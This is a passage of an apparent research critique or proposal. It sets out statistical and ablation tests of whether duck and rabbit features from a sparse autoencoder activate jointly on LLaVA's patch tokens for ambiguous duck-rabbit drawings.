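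The next step is to count the patches where duck and rabbit features are both active, including only patches on the figure so that activity on blank paper doesn't contribute. This count should be compared with what independent placement would give. If a figure covers 60 patches, with duck features on 20 and rabbit features on 15, the expected number of shared patches is 20 × 15/60 = 5. A count of five would show joint activation with no sign that the features exclude each other. A count of zero would suggest that they do, although a fragmented SAE could produce the same result.

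Agate's study lacks the baseline with shuffled duck and rabbit labels. Here, that baseline would be the number of shared patches found under each shuffle. If 9 of 999 shuffles gave at least as many shared patches as the true labels, the p-value would be (9 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.01. Every shuffle uses the same ambiguous drawings, so the similarity between drawings affects the baseline as well as the result. The p-value therefore doesn't depend on assuming that twelve similar duck-rabbits are independent tests.

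This analysis should be repeated with several SAEs trained from different random starts and with different limits on active features, say 32, 128 and 512. Given Li's results, selecting the duck and rabbit features afresh in each SAE is safer than matching them by direction. The number of shared patches will rise with the limit for every kind of picture, but the gap between the ambiguous drawings and the plain ones should persist.

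Two linear probes on the patch tokens would provide a check on joint activation without an SAE. One should be trained to separate ducks from animals other than rabbits, and the other to separate rabbits from animals other than ducks. A single probe trained on ducks against rabbits couldn't show joint activation, because a higher score for one animal would always mean a lower score for the other.

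One could test whether these features affect LLaVA's answer by removing the rabbit features from only the shared patches and checking whether the probability of "rabbit" falls, then doing the same for the duck. The edit should subtract only those features' contribution from each token. With Agate's SAE, the edited tokens would go straight to the projector. Removing equally active but unrelated features from the same patches would show how much any such edit disturbs the answer. If removing each animal's features lowered mainly that animal's probability, the shared patches would contain evidence for both animals that LLaVA can use.

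That would still leave open whether the two features represent two readings or describe one in-between shape, the doubt that Clarke and colleagues' examples raise. Drawing a duck's body under the ambiguous head could help distinguish these possibilities. If the model had been representing two alternatives, the duck features should become stronger and the rabbit features weaker on the head's own patches. If the features only described the head's shape, adding the body should change their balance very little.
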